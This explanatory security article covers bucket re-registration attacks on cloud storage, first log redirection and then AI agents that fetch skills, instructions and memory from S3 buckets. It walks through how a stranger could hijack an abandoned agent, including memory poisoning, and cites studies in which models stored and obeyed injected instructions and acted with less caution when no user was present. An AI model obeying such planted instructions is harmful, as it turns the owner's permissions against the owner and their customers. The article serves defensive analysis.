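
An attacker can learn a great deal about an organisation's systems from its logs. If nobody reads a log archive until there is an incident, its owner might not notice for months that new entries have stopped arriving.

Unit 42's simulated attacker could already delete the victim's bucket, so the technique was a way for someone with limited access to gain more. Google's standard Storage Admin role lets its holder delete buckets but doesn't include the permission required to change where a log sink sends its data. A storage administrator could still redirect the logs by deleting the destination bucket and recreating it under the same name elsewhere. The same was true of Pub/Sub and Storage Transfer Service.

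A stranger with no access could do this only if the owner deleted the bucket but forgot about the stream sending data to it. Google Cloud advises customers who delete a log sink's destination to delete the sink too.

Azure limits the reuse of names, so Unit 42 could redirect logs only to another subscription within the same tenant. That could still help an employee or intruder who had more rights in one department's subscription than in another's.

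The Azure test used Azure Monitor, which exports logs and performance data. Its settings store the destination's full resource ID, which identifies both the subscription and the storage account. But Azure Monitor sent the data to the destination's web address, which contains only the account name. Azure could have used the resource ID to detect the change of subscription, but didn't. Microsoft responded to Unit 42's findings by referring customers to its guidance on abandoned DNS records.

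Google Cloud log sinks now stop sending entries to a bucket if its parent project changes, according to the *Logging release notes* for 22 June 2026. This should stop the attack on logs even when the bucket's name stays the same. It's unclear whether Pub/Sub and Storage Transfer Service now make the same check. Unit 42 doesn't report a comparable change to S3 replication or Amazon Data Firehose, but points AWS customers to account regional namespaces and to policies that block writing to outside accounts.

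Unit 42 expects such attacks to be hard to detect, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that none have happened.

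## How AI agents load code, instructions and memory from buckets

An agent's developer may store some of the files that shape its behaviour outside the program, including the text that describes its task. If those files are in a bucket, the developer can change what the agent does by uploading new versions, and anyone who re-registers the bucket after its deletion could do the same. In 2026, AWS made loading instructions from a bucket a standard feature of its agent service, but customers must make sure the bucket is trustworthy.

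### The parts of an agent

A storage bucket may hold five parts of an agent. The program code passes text to the AI model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The model's weights are the numbers that determine that output. Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or SKILL.md, contain text that the agent reads as guidance. Tool definitions describe the outside services the agent can call. Agent memory is stored notes or session state that the agent reads in later runs.

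A re-registered bucket affects an agent only when the agent next reads from it. If the developer copies a file into the program at build time, whoever re-registered the bucket can't replace that copy until the next build, but a file that the agent fetches for every session could change from one session to the next.

| Part | When the agent or its developer usually loads it | What a replacement could change | Checks in the setups described below |
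|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | At build or start | Anything the agent does, whatever the model decides | Account number in the address of a private container image |
| Model weights | When the model starts | The model's answers and choices; some formats also run code | None needed for a hosted model; otherwise up to the developer |
| Instruction files | At build, in each session or on a schedule | The agent's task, rules and methods | None for skills loaded from S3 |
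| Tool definitions | When the developer connects a tool | Where the agent sends requests, and what they contain | Optional field for the bucket owner's account |
| Agent memory | At the start of a conversation | What the agent believes about its user and earlier work | Account number for AWS's managed memory; none mentioned for a self-built one |

The sample permissions for agents in AWS's *Security and access controls* include the owner's account number for a private container image, but only the name for a bucket. A stranger can therefore get a deleted bucket's old address by re-registering its name, whereas reusing the name of someone else's image repository gives the stranger a different address.

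Program code can also come directly from a bucket, as in the AgentCore toolkit flaw. Many agents call a model that another company hosts, so they have no weights file for a stranger to replace. AWS's service, for example, can use models from OpenAI and Google as well as those on Amazon's own platform. Developers who run their own model need to protect its weights file, as the Vertex AI flaws showed.

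agent-skills.md's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* describes how a developer defines a tool by uploading a description of a web service to S3 and linking it to the agent's gateway, which forwards the agent's requests. A false description could redirect those requests by giving another server's address. AWS's *class S3ApiSchema* documents an optional field for the bucket owner's account number, but AWS's example omits it, so a developer who copies the example gives AWS no account number to check the bucket's owner against.

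### The AWS sample that Snyk audited

AWS publishes sample skills for AI agents. A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file and sometimes scripts, which an agent loads when it needs them for a task. One sample helps developers choose and deploy the services in AgentCore, according to its marketplace page, skills.sh's *aws-agentic-ai*. Snyk, a security company, rated this sample a medium risk in its 27 April audit, *aws-agentic-ai* (2026).

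Snyk was mainly concerned about one of the skill's documents, which covers keeping an agent's files between runs. It includes code that fetches CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md from an S3 bucket when a session starts and writes them into the agent's workspace. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads CLAUDE.md as standing instructions for a project. Snyk warned that the downloaded text "directly controls agent prompts/behavior".

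The skill teaches a developer, or a coding agent working for one, how to build other agents. Installing it doesn't by itself connect anyone to that bucket. Agents built from its example, however, would fetch their instructions from a bucket. If the builder's company later deleted the bucket and a stranger re-registered it, the next session would copy the stranger's instructions into the workspace, unless the code checked the bucket's owner or the files' contents.

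Snyk describes an ordinary S3 download and mentions no check of the owner or the contents, but it has not been confirmed whether the sample makes either check. S3's ownership check is optional, so the download would work without it. Snyk filed the problem under "unverifiable external dependency", which is a general category rather than a finding about this code.

The bucket name in the sample is generic and probably a placeholder. A developer who forgot to replace it would depend on whichever customer holds that name, even if the developer's company had never owned a bucket with that name. The Azure placeholder `accountname` carried the same risk.

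Two other auditors approved the sample on the same day. Socket's *aws-agentic-ai* (2026) passed it after checking for malicious behaviour, hidden code and similar problems. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *aws-agentic-ai* (2026) rated it safe but noted that external data could allow prompt injection. These results are compatible with Snyk's, because the sample contains no known malware and Snyk warned about what could happen if someone else controlled the files it loads.

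In September 2026, Snyk audited a nearly identical skill and gave the same kind of problem a risk score of 0.30, compared with 1.00 in April. This time it stated that an attack requires an outsider to be able to write to the bucket. A lower score is reasonable while the developer owns the bucket and restricts access to it. But if an outsider re-registers the bucket after it is deleted, they own it and can write to it.

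The April sample probably had few users. The skills.sh page *sample-agent-skills-for-builders* lists 10 installs for it and 85 for the whole collection of ten skills. The sample matters more as an early example of a method AWS soon built into its own service.

### Instructions from S3 as a standard feature

AgentCore includes a harness, ready-made code for running an agent. In May 2026, AWS required skills to be in the harness's file system before an agent could use them, and recommended building them into the container image for production. In early June, Jinno, an engineer at a Japanese consulting company, noticed that the harness could now load skills from S3 and Git.

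According to AWS's *Skills*, the harness fetches a skill when a user or program first calls the agent in a session, and keeps the files until the session ends. It puts a short description of each skill into the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's request, and the model can then open the full instructions with a tool. The harness fetches the files again for each new session "to guarantee freshness", so neither the developer nor a new bucket owner would need to redeploy the agent after changing a skill.

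The setting for an S3 skill has only one field, the address, according to AWS's CloudFormation template reference, with no place for the expected owner, a version number or a hash. AWS states in its security guidance that the harness treats skills as trusted and doesn't inspect their content or source. Customers must check that the bucket is trustworthy and review the files themselves. A review before deployment wouldn't cover files that a stranger uploaded later.

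If the harness can't fetch a skill because its bucket is missing, it stops and returns an error, and AWS promises that it never skips a skill silently. Daily users of an agent would probably notice that it had stopped working, whereas bignum could still install without its bucket. But if a stranger re-registered the bucket between two sessions and stored files under the expected object keys, the harness might not return an error.

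Correcting the harness's own settings may not remove every stale reference. An application can specify extra skills each time it calls the agent, and if one has the same name as a default skill, the harness uses the application's version. An old bucket address could therefore remain in an application that the harness's owner doesn't maintain.

Jinno (2026), in *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Managed Harness Skills now support loading from S3*, tested the feature with two harmless skills. The first was a glossary of invented company projects. Once Jinno had given the agent permission to read the bucket, it used the glossary to answer a question about a project called Phoenix. The second skill told the agent to count business days with a Python script instead of counting them itself. The agent ran the script and correctly reported 22 business days in July 2026.

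The test shows both effects that a replacement could have, although it wasn't about security. Text from the bucket changed an answer, and a script from the bucket ran in the agent's environment. Jinno considers it an advantage that developers can update a skill by replacing its files. To fix an access error, Jinno gave the agent a standard AWS policy for reading S3 in general. Even a policy limited to that bucket wouldn't protect against re-registration.

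Agents can also use a bucket as a shared folder. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports bring-your-own file system* (2026) announces a feature that connects a file system to every session and synchronises it with an S3 bucket. AWS suggests using it for skills, tool libraries and knowledge bases. Several agents can share the file system, so one changed file could affect all of them.

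This arrangement may be harder to hijack than a plain S3 address because the agent's settings identify an access point, a separate resource that AWS has customers create for the file system, instead of the bucket. It's unclear whether synchronisation would continue if someone deleted the bucket and a stranger re-registered its name. S3 replication did continue in Unit 42's test, so the access point may not protect customers.

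A company's internal catalogue can spread a bad skill to other teams. AWS's Agent Registry can now store skill packages and synchronise them from an S3 object. The registry keeps its own copy, so a re-registered bucket would have no effect until the next synchronisation. After that, agents that never contacted the bucket could receive the replacement skill from a catalogue their company trusts.

### Why text differs from a binary

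The attacker who hijacked bignum had to write a program that did the original's work while stealing data. An attacker who replaces an agent's instruction file only has to write instructions in ordinary language. This doesn't exploit a software flaw, because the agent is supposed to read the file and act on it. The attack succeeds if the model follows the new instructions.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the lack of a boundary between data and instructions. An agent summarising an email should treat the email as data, so a command in it is out of place and the model may ignore it, but a SKILL.md file is expected to contain commands. The skill format gives those commands the authority of the agent's operator, and the model has no obvious way to distinguish a stranger's commands from the developer's.

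An altered instruction also gives scanners less to look for than a malicious binary, which may contain recognisable code. The instruction may be a single plausible sentence, such as one giving a new address for weekly reports. Text is no harder than a binary to protect with a hash or signature, but the S3 skill setting has no field for either.

A user's earlier approval of a skill may carry over to its replacement. Li and colleagues describe a trust model in which the user approves a skill once and isn't asked again. A skill can also list tools that the agent may use without asking. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Maliciousness* that in at least one major agent, this list removes confirmation prompts for the listed tools but doesn't block any others. Jinno's second skill used the list to approve the shell, which runs commands on the computer. The list is part of SKILL.md,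 so whoever replaces that file can also change which actions need approval.

The possible damage depends on where the agent runs. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API but can run with the user's full permissions in Claude Code, which now offers optional isolation. In an isolated environment without passwords or network access, a false instruction may do little more than produce a wrong answer.

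Attackers have already used malicious skills on a large scale. Li and colleagues report that a campaign in February 2026 compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace to steal credentials. Another campaign, in July, reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. In a December 2025 demonstration, researchers used a skill to run real ransomware. The harmful skills in these cases came through marketplaces or direct installation, and many contained malicious code as well as text. These cases are evidence that skills can deliver an attack, but they don't show how often a model would follow instructions in a file that changed in a bucket.

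The incidents also don't provide a success rate for any current model. Measuring one would require giving the same agent an altered instruction file many times and counting how often it complied. The result would depend heavily on the instruction's wording. A model might refuse to collect passwords but accept a new address for reports, since a real developer might make that change. Tests with hostile emails or web pages might underestimate the rate for instruction files, because models have more reason to distrust emails and web pages.

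### Agent memory

Memory files are like instruction files, except that the agent often writes them itself. In AWS re:Post's *agentcore runtime support for shared filesystem mounts s3 files efs across sessions*, a developer describes a personal assistant with long-term memory. A background program organises its notes into topic files and an index called MEMORY.md, and the assistant reads them at the start of every conversation. The developer had written about 200 lines of code to copy the files between the agent and storage.

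A stranger who controlled the assistant's memory files could add false notes about its user, such as that the user has already approved a certain kind of payment or prefers a particular supplier. The assistant could act on such a note weeks later, in an unrelated conversation. The stranger might also receive private information, because the assistant would save new notes to the same bucket if its permissions still allowed it. Li and colleagues list altered memory files as one way an attack can continue beyond the session in which it began.

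An agent's memory is harder to check than a program file. A publisher can release a hash with each version of an installer, but an agent's notes may change after every conversation, so a fixed hash would soon reject genuine notes. The agent would have to sign its notes with a key stored outside the bucket. Even then, a stranger who re-registered the bucket could replace newer notes with an old signed copy, much like the replay attacks on package managers. The bucket would be empty at first, but the stranger could keep copies of any notes the agent uploaded afterwards.

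Developers can avoid the problem by letting the cloud provider manage the memory. In AWS's sample permissions, AgentCore's managed memory has an identifier that includes the customer's account number. AWS's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)* describes another option, in which the service stores a session's files and the developer doesn't supply a bucket. Re-registering a bucket name wouldn't redirect either kind of storage. The re:Post developer's code backed up the files to S3, so its safety would depend on whether it checked the bucket's owner.

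### How many skills load remote content

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, studied 3,984 skills for Snyk in early February 2026. They scanned every skill on the marketplace ClawHub and the 100 most used on skills.sh. Two of their measurements concern remote content:

| Category | What it includes | ClawHub | skills.sh top 100 | Confirmed malicious skills |
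|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party content | Skills that fetch and process untrusted material, such as web pages, forum posts or outside code repositories | 17.7% | 9% | 54% |
| Unverifiable dependencies | Skills that fetch scripts, settings or instructions that could control the agent while it runs | 2.9% | 2% | 21% |

The second category is closer to the sample that Snyk audited in April. Both categories cover web addresses in general, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't say how many of those addresses point to buckets, or how many of the buckets have been deleted. The percentages measure exposure rather than malice, so a skill that reads the news belongs in the first category even if its author is honest and the site is well run.

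If the ClawHub percentages refer to all 3,984 skills, they represent about 705 and 115 skills. They may not, because the study's figures are slightly inconsistent. It lists 34 ClawHub skills with passwords or keys written into them as 0.7%, but 34 is 0.9% of 3,984. The scanner also used language models to judge the skills, and the researchers' accuracy figures are strongest for its most serious categories, which don't include these two.

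Newer data suggest that network access is common among skills. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 listings from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, in July and August 2026 and found evidence of outgoing network access in 31% and of the ability to run shell commands in half. Network access is a much broader category than loading instructions, since it includes skills that only send a message. The sample also left out the most and least popular skills, so 31% isn't an estimate for the marketplaces as a whole.

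Some skill listings point to code repositories that no longer exist. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and excluded 7,353 of them (17.3%) for this reason. The skill format was only about two months old at the time, which shows how quickly references to agent files can go out of date. The paper doesn't report whether anyone could have claimed the missing repositories' names, which would depend on GitHub's rules rather than a storage service's.

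Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, load instructions on a schedule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reproduce Moltbook's HEARTBEAT.md file, which an agent follows every few hours without supervision. The agent first fetches the current version number from Moltbook's website. If it is newer than the saved one, the agent downloads new copies of SKILL.md and HEARTBEAT.md over the old ones. The published steps don't include checking a hash or signature.

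The version number doesn't protect the agent because it comes from the same website as the files, so whoever controls the site can announce a new version and supply its contents. A replacement HEARTBEAT.md could also change where the agent looks for its next update. Recovering the original address then wouldn't be enough to repair the agent.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that Moltbook's operator could hijack all 1.5 million of its users. That is an upper limit, since it assumes that every user's agent runs the scheduled check and obeys the new text. Moltbook serves these files from its own domain, so this risk comes from the operator or someone who takes over the site. An agent that checked a bucket address and obeyed the files there in the same way would also be exposed to anyone who re-registered the bucket after it was deleted.

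### Stale addresses in generated code

A coding agent can also put a stale bucket address into someone else's software by copying it from an old manual or reproducing it from its model's training data. Even after a project corrects its documentation, as Emscripten's developers did with `mozilla-games`, earlier copies can remain online and in training data.

Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, studied a similar problem in other kinds of resources. They turned programming questions from Stack Overflow into 439,138 prompts for four GPT and Llama models, then checked the packages, web domains, GitHub accounts and automation plugins in the answers.

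All four models referred to resources that didn't exist, and most of the automation plugins they recommended were invented. A stranger could register some of these names before a developer used the code, which resembles bucket squatting. The models also suggested outdated components, including some that their owners had removed or moved. Those cases are closer to re-registration, because the old address was once correct and a stranger may be able to take it over.

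Li and Gao's main categories don't include storage buckets, so the study can't show how often models produce a stale bucket address. The models it studied are also old by late-2026 standards. Newer coding agents can search current documentation and test an address before using it, which should catch many invented names. But these agents can also run the commands they write, so a bad address may cause harm before anyone reads the code.

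When Li and Gao told the models to confirm that each package existed and then rewrite the code, the rate of invented packages roughly halved. The same check would help with a deleted bucket only while its name remained unclaimed. Once someone re-registered the bucket, an agent that checked only that the address existed could conclude that it was correct.

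## Whether an abandoned agent could be taken over unnoticed

An abandoned agent is one that keeps running although nobody supervises or maintains it. A stranger could take over such an agent by re-registering the bucket that holds its instructions or code, and in some arrangements the owner might not notice. As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe this happening. The attack needs all of the following:

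- The agent still has a computer to run on and, in most cases, access to a model.
- Its bucket disappears while the agent survives.
- The agent reads the bucket again instead of using a local copy.
- The stranger can claim the name, and the storage service allows the agent's request.
- Nothing checks who owns the bucket or whether the file is genuine.
- The new owner can supply a file that the agent can use.
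- The model acts on the file, if it contains instructions rather than code.

### What keeps an abandoned agent running

A program on an office computer runs until someone switches the machine off, and one on a rented server runs until the payments stop. Access to a hosted model usually ends sooner. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, prepaid credits expire one year after purchase, or after 180 days if the customer bought them in Japan after 13 November 2026. Anthropic's credits also expire after one year, and the company doesn't extend them.

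Automatic top-ups can remove this limit, because an agent that has them can keep buying access for as long as the payment card works. OpenAI turns them on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, while Anthropic customers have to turn them on themselves.

The model itself may be retired first. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail. The 2025 models that Anthropic has retired lasted 12 to 14 months from the date in each model's name. An agent tied to one of them would have stopped working about a year after the model came out, unless someone changed its settings. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's hardware has neither limit.

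Many abandoned agents will therefore stop much sooner than ordinary abandoned software. The Houseparty app was still requesting updates from watchTowr's bucket more than three years after the service closed, but those requests didn't require a paid model.

Ordinary software often outlives the services it contacts. In *When Apps Outlive Vendors*, Kang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) examined 61,500 Android apps, mostly for controlling household devices, that were no longer in Google's store or hadn't been updated in two years. Every app contained at least one web domain that was unreachable, had changed owner or appeared on a blocklist. A stranger can't necessarily register an unreachable domain, so the study doesn't show that every app could be hijacked.

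### When the bucket disappears first

If the agent and its bucket are in the same cloud account, closing the account usually shuts down both, which is a serious objection to the idea that an abandoned agent could be taken over. AWS cuts off a closed account's access to its services, and requests from other accounts to the closed account's resources should fail too. AWS keeps the account's contents for 90 days in case the customer reopens it, then deletes them.

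The bucket's name probably stays unavailable during those 90 days. In *Cannot re-create S3 bucket present in a deleted account*, a question on AWS's community forum, a customer reports trying to reuse a bucket name about a month after closing the account that held it. S3 reported that the name was taken, and requests to the old bucket returned `AllAccessDisabled` instead of `NoSuchBucket`. The accepted answer is to wait 90 days or reopen the account, but another reply warns that the wait could be much longer. AWS's page on closing accounts doesn't mention bucket names.

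An agent hosted in the closed account would therefore stop running about three months before a stranger could claim the bucket. This rules out the simplest scenario, in which a company goes bankrupt, stops paying for its only cloud account and leaves a working agent behind.

The objection also applies to some agents hosted elsewhere. If an agent on an office computer signs its requests with keys from the closed account, S3 should reject those requests, even if a stranger has made the new bucket public. The agent can still fetch the file after the closure only if it downloads it anonymously or uses keys from an account that still exists.

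An agent can also lose its bucket while its account stays open, if someone deletes a bucket that looks unused during a routine clean-up. The agent, its permissions and the payment card stay in place, and the bucket's name may become available much sooner than after an account closure. This is probably the most likely way for an agent to keep running after its bucket is gone. Aqua Security found the same kind of partial removal among CDK users.

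Large companies often have many AWS accounts. One team might close an account that contains a shared bucket without knowing that another team's agent depends on the bucket. The agent would still have its own computer and valid keys.

An individual could lose a bucket without deciding to delete it. AWS closes a free account after six months, or earlier if the free credits run out. If the user doesn't upgrade within 90 days of being notified, AWS deletes the account's contents. A hobbyist who stored an agent's instructions in a free account could lose the bucket about nine months after opening the account, while the agent kept running on a computer at home.

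The bucket may also have belonged to someone else from the start, such as a software vendor or a volunteer who published a set of skills. The agent's owner then has no control over the deletion and may never hear about it, and the vendor or volunteer may not know that the agent exists.

### From a deleted bucket to a new file

Someone who re-registers a deleted bucket gains nothing if the agent uses a local copy. AWS's agent harness fetches skills stored in S3 again in each session, but it can also load skills from AWS's own collection, a Git repository or files already on the agent's system. Re-registering a bucket wouldn't affect skills from those other sources.

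The bucket's name must also be in the global namespace, because a stranger can't claim a name that AWS reserves for an account. The agent's permissions offer little protection, since they often identify the bucket by name alone.

The new owner then has to supply a suitable file. The access log shows the object key that the caller requests, and a key ending in `SKILL.md` would mean the caller is probably an agent. The log doesn't contain the old file or describe the agent's tools. If the agent expects a program, the new owner has to supply one that runs on the agent's system. Kang and colleagues describe an imaginary attacker who studies an abandoned app's code to learn what reply it expects from its server, but the new owner usually can't study a private agent's code.

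Text instructions make a takeover easier because a language model can read a file in almost any format, and the stranger can write general instructions without knowing exactly which tools the agent has. But without the old file, the stranger may not know what the agent used to do and so can't reliably make it continue its normal work. The bignum attacker had an advantage because the original package was public.

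### Replaced code and replaced instructions

Replaced code, as in the AgentCore toolkit flaw, doesn't depend on the model, so it would still work after the model is retired or the credits run out. In that case the stranger has taken over an ordinary program, as with bignum, and its past as an AI agent matters only because of the permissions it holds.

Replaced instructions have an effect only if the model follows them. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether agents do so when they run without a user present. The researchers tested a personal assistant that wakes on a schedule and carries out the tasks in a HEARTBEAT.md file, as Moltbook's agents do. Because the attacker couldn't edit this file directly, the researchers hid an instruction in something the agent would read, such as an email, and checked whether the agent copied it into the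 file and then obeyed it in later sessions.

The five models differed greatly in how often they stored the harmful instruction. GPT-5.4 stored it in one of 30 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three and Qwen3-235B in 28. Once an instruction was in the file, the models usually followed it. They carried out 82% to 100% of their stored instructions in the first scheduled session and at least 75% in the fifth.

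A stranger who controls the bucket doesn't need the model to agree to store anything. But those high rates can't be applied directly to a stranger's file, because they cover only instructions the model had already accepted once. GPT-5.4's rate of 100% is based on a single instruction. The study doesn't show what the model would have done if someone had put the other 29 straight into its file. It might have refused them again, or it might have been more likely to follow them because they came from its own task list.

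A model can be less cautious when no user is present. GLM-5 stored nine instructions in its long-term memory but carried out only four of them when a user later raised a related subject. It often asked the user to confirm before sending data to an unfamiliar address. In the scheduled sessions, where nobody could confirm anything, it carried out all 12 of the instructions it had stored at least once. The best models available in December 2026 are newer than these and may behave differently.

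A refusal may not end the attack. If the agent reads its instructions every day and keeps no memory of earlier runs, the stranger can replace the text and try again the next day.

### An invented example

Suppose a small travel company runs an agent on an office computer. At six each morning, the agent downloads a page of instructions from a bucket, reads overnight emails from hotels and sends the staff a summary. The employee who built it buys $60 of model credits on 1 March, with automatic top-ups turned off, and leaves the company soon after. Each run costs 20 cents, and the model stays available all year.

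On 1 June, a colleague clearing out old storage deletes the bucket. The agent has spent $18.40 by then. From the next morning, each run fails at the download, before the program contacts the model, so the remaining $41.60 stays unspent. The program writes an error to a log on the office computer every day for three months.

On 1 September, a stranger re-registers the bucket and stores a new instruction file before the morning run. What happens next depends on how the agent fetches the file:

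| Stage | Plain download | Signed read limited to the owner's account | File with a pinned hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner edits the instructions before June | The next run uses the new version | The next run uses the new version | The agent rejects the new version until someone updates the hash |
| The bucket is missing, June to August | Daily errors | Daily errors | Daily errors |
| The stranger's file is in place from September | The errors stop, and the model receives the stranger's instructions | S3 refuses the request, and the errors continue | The agent discards the file, and the errors continue |

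With the plain download, the stranger could use the agent for up to 181 mornings, until the credits expire at the end of February. At 20 cents a run, $5.40 would still be unspent. A more demanding task that cost $2 a run would use up the credits in about three weeks.

The signed read includes the company's account number as a condition, so a bucket in another account can't satisfy it. This remains true even if the company closes its account, because AWS never reuses the number of a permanently closed account. A signature without that condition wouldn't provide this protection.

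The pinned hash is inconvenient here because it has to be stored outside the bucket. The employee put the instructions in a bucket so that they could be changed without any work on the office computer, but each change now requires a new hash on that computer.

*Zombies in Alternate Realities*, a study of systems that link to internet domain names, also shows the difference between checking once and checking every time. In two systems that verify a domain's owner only when they create the link, 15% and 24% of the links remained after that owner no longer controlled the domain. A third system verifies the link at each use, so by design it has no such outdated links. A developer who confirms the bucket's owner only while building the agent is checking once, as the first two systems do.

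### Who could notice

In the example, the company has some warning at first, from three months of daily errors and a missing summary. But the person who understood the errors has left, and the staff may assume that someone cancelled the summary on purpose.

With a plain download, the errors stop once the stranger supplies a file. Anyone watching only for failures would think the problem was fixed, and an automatic alert might close itself. If the program had kept an old copy of the instructions as a fallback, it might never have visibly failed. AWS's harness would stop with an error instead, but if the agent is unattended, nobody may read it.

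The model provider would still have useful records. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by API key and model. In the example, the company's usage would fall to zero in June and resume in September, which would be hard to explain if nobody had repaired the agent. A hosted model's provider also receives the new instructions, because the agent sends them with each request, but they may not show that they came from a stranger.

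Emails about failed payments or model retirements might also alert the owner. OpenAI emails customers when an automatic payment fails. Anthropic emails customers still using a model it plans to retire, with at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Either email could remind a company that it has a forgotten agent, but wouldn't reveal that the agent's instructions had changed. The emails might also go to the former employee.

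The company that hosts the agent could see changes in computing time and network traffic. A sudden connection to an unfamiliar server would be suspicious, but someone who re-registered the agent's bucket might not need that connection. The bignum malware sent stolen data to the same bucket it was downloaded from, and an agent's traffic to its usual bucket would look ordinary. A small office also may not keep records of network traffic.

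People who receive the agent's work perhaps have the best chance of noticing, if they still expect it. The stranger doesn't have the old instructions, so when the agent resumes, its summaries might look different or never arrive. If nobody reads the agent's results, the stranger can change its purpose with little chance of discovery, although the provider, the bank and the host would all have evidence of its activity.

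### What the new controller gains

A stranger who takes over an agent can use the permissions it already had. In the example, the stranger could read the company's email from hotels and send messages from its address. They could ask customers to pay a deposit into a different bank account, and the request would come from the company's real mailbox.

A stranger who replaces the agent's instructions can make it do only what its tools allow. If the agent can summarise emails but not send them, a new instruction can't make it send them. Replaced code can do more, because it can use anything available to the program's user account. It could send the stranger the mailbox password or the model key to use elsewhere. Stolen credentials would still work after the agent was turned off, so the company would also have to replace them.

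Controlling the bucket doesn't by itself give the stranger access to the company's cloud account or its account with the model provider. Some of the agent's permissions may also have expired. Many companies cancel employees' access when they leave, and an agent that used a departing employee's login would lose its access at the same time. The most dangerous abandoned agent is one with its own login, broad permissions and a reliable source of payment.

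### Known cases

Published attacks and experiments resemble parts of this attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker added an instruction to Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, in July 2025. Amazon distributed it in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's official extension for Visual Studio Code. The instruction was to delete local files and cloud resources, but it failed because of a syntax error, and Amazon removed it in the next version. The attacker used an access token with excessive permissions rather than a bucket, but the case shows that a trusted channel can deliver a hostile instruction to agents.

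The closest test of re-registration concerns GitHub. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 agent skills in two marketplaces that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have claimed. They reserved the account names to prevent this and reported no attack. Of the affected skills with download figures, half had 25 downloads or fewer, but one had 2,032. More skills may be vulnerable, because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars.

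These marketplaces fetch a skill from GitHub when a user installs it. A stranger who claimed one of the repositories could therefore have reached new users, but not necessarily agents that already had a copy. An agent that reads a bucket in every session is more exposed.

Links to agents' tools go out of date in the same way. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports 1,379 dead links to MCP servers, 212 of which (15%) led to GitHub accounts that a stranger could re-register. Li and colleagues also say an attacker could hijack a trusted skill by claiming an abandoned name, but the ClawHavoc campaign they discuss instead used names that resembled those of popular skills.

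None of the cases that do involve buckets included a stranger changing an agent's instructions. The bignum attacker re-registered a bucket to replace ordinary software. The flaw in AWS's Security Agent programs involved an AI tool and an unchecked bucket, but it exposed source code that customers uploaded and didn't let a stranger change the agent's instructions. In Unit 42's tests, data kept flowing to a bucket after its owner changed, but the researchers didn't test an agent that reads its instructions from a bucket.

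The lack of a known case is weak evidence that such takeovers will remain rare. AWS's harness has loaded skills from S3 only since about June 2026, so probably few of the buckets it uses have been abandoned yet. An owner who has forgotten an agent is also unlikely to investigate it, let alone publish a report.

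## What prevents a takeover and who can still apply it

A bucket's owner can prevent a takeover by not deleting the bucket. Once the name is free, protection depends on the developers of software that still uses it, the organisation running that software, or someone willing to register the name and keep it. Most of these defences have to be in place before the bucket is deleted, so it is too late to apply them to many of the old programs in watchTowr's logs.

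### Keeping the bucket

AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket* recommends emptying an unused bucket instead of deleting it, and blocking requests to it if necessary. Programs that still fetch from the bucket get an error, as they would if it had been deleted, but nobody else can create a bucket with the same name and serve them files while the empty one exists.

The owner can also keep using the bucket to repair old software. As Schneier points out, a vendor that loses its update bucket also loses its means of sending a fix. If GitUp's developers had kept theirs, they could have used the old update list to offer a signed release that checked a new address. They could have estimated from the access log how many copies still needed that release.

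Keeping a bucket prevents a takeover only if nobody deletes it by accident. Unit 42 recommends giving very few people permission to delete buckets and sending an alert when someone tries to delete one that holds sensitive data. An owner can also attach a bucket policy that forbids deletion. AWS Elastic Beanstalk does this by default for the buckets it creates, so an administrator has to remove the policy before deleting one.

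The owner also has to keep the account open. A company that shuts down, or a hobbyist whose free account expires, will eventually lose the bucket regardless of its settings.

Owners who still want to delete a bucket should first find out who uses it. AWS suggests counting requests until they reach zero and then waiting, with 14 days as a reasonable default. It also tells owners to check every reference to the bucket, including connections to other companies' systems. Owners should stop any log delivery to the bucket before deleting it.

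Two weeks without requests is weak evidence that a bucket is unused. A program that runs once a quarter could easily make no requests during the grace period, and the `mozilla-games` bucket received a request more than nine years after Emscripten's documentation stopped mentioning it. Requests to a well-known bucket might never fall to zero, because scanners keep visiting it. According to AWS's own guide, keeping the old bucket indefinitely is safest.

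### Amazon's account regional namespaces

On 12 March 2026, AWS introduced account regional namespaces, which are sets of bucket names reserved for one account in one region. No other account can ever use those names. AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* gives the example `mybucket-123456789012-us-east-1-an`. The customer chooses `mybucket`, and the rest is a fixed suffix made up of the customer's 12-digit account number, the region and `an`. The letters stand for "account namespace", according to One Cloud Please's *Bucketsquatting is (Finally) Dead* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who had pressed AWS on the problem for about a decade.

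When someone tries to create a bucket with this kind of name, S3 compares the account number in the suffix with that of the account making the request. If they differ, S3 rejects the request with the error `InvalidBucketNamespace`. A stranger can't get around this by requesting the same text as an ordinary global name, because global names must not include such a suffix, according to the error message reproduced in 3 Hops' *AWS S3 Account Regional Namespaces*.

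The rule still applies after the owner deletes the bucket, so only the owner can create it again. Even closing the account shouldn't release the name, because AWS never gives a closed account's number to another customer.

This protects people who download files, and they don't have to do anything special. S3 enforces the rule when someone creates a bucket, so an old browser or a simple install script benefits as much as a carefully written program, as long as it has the new kind of address.

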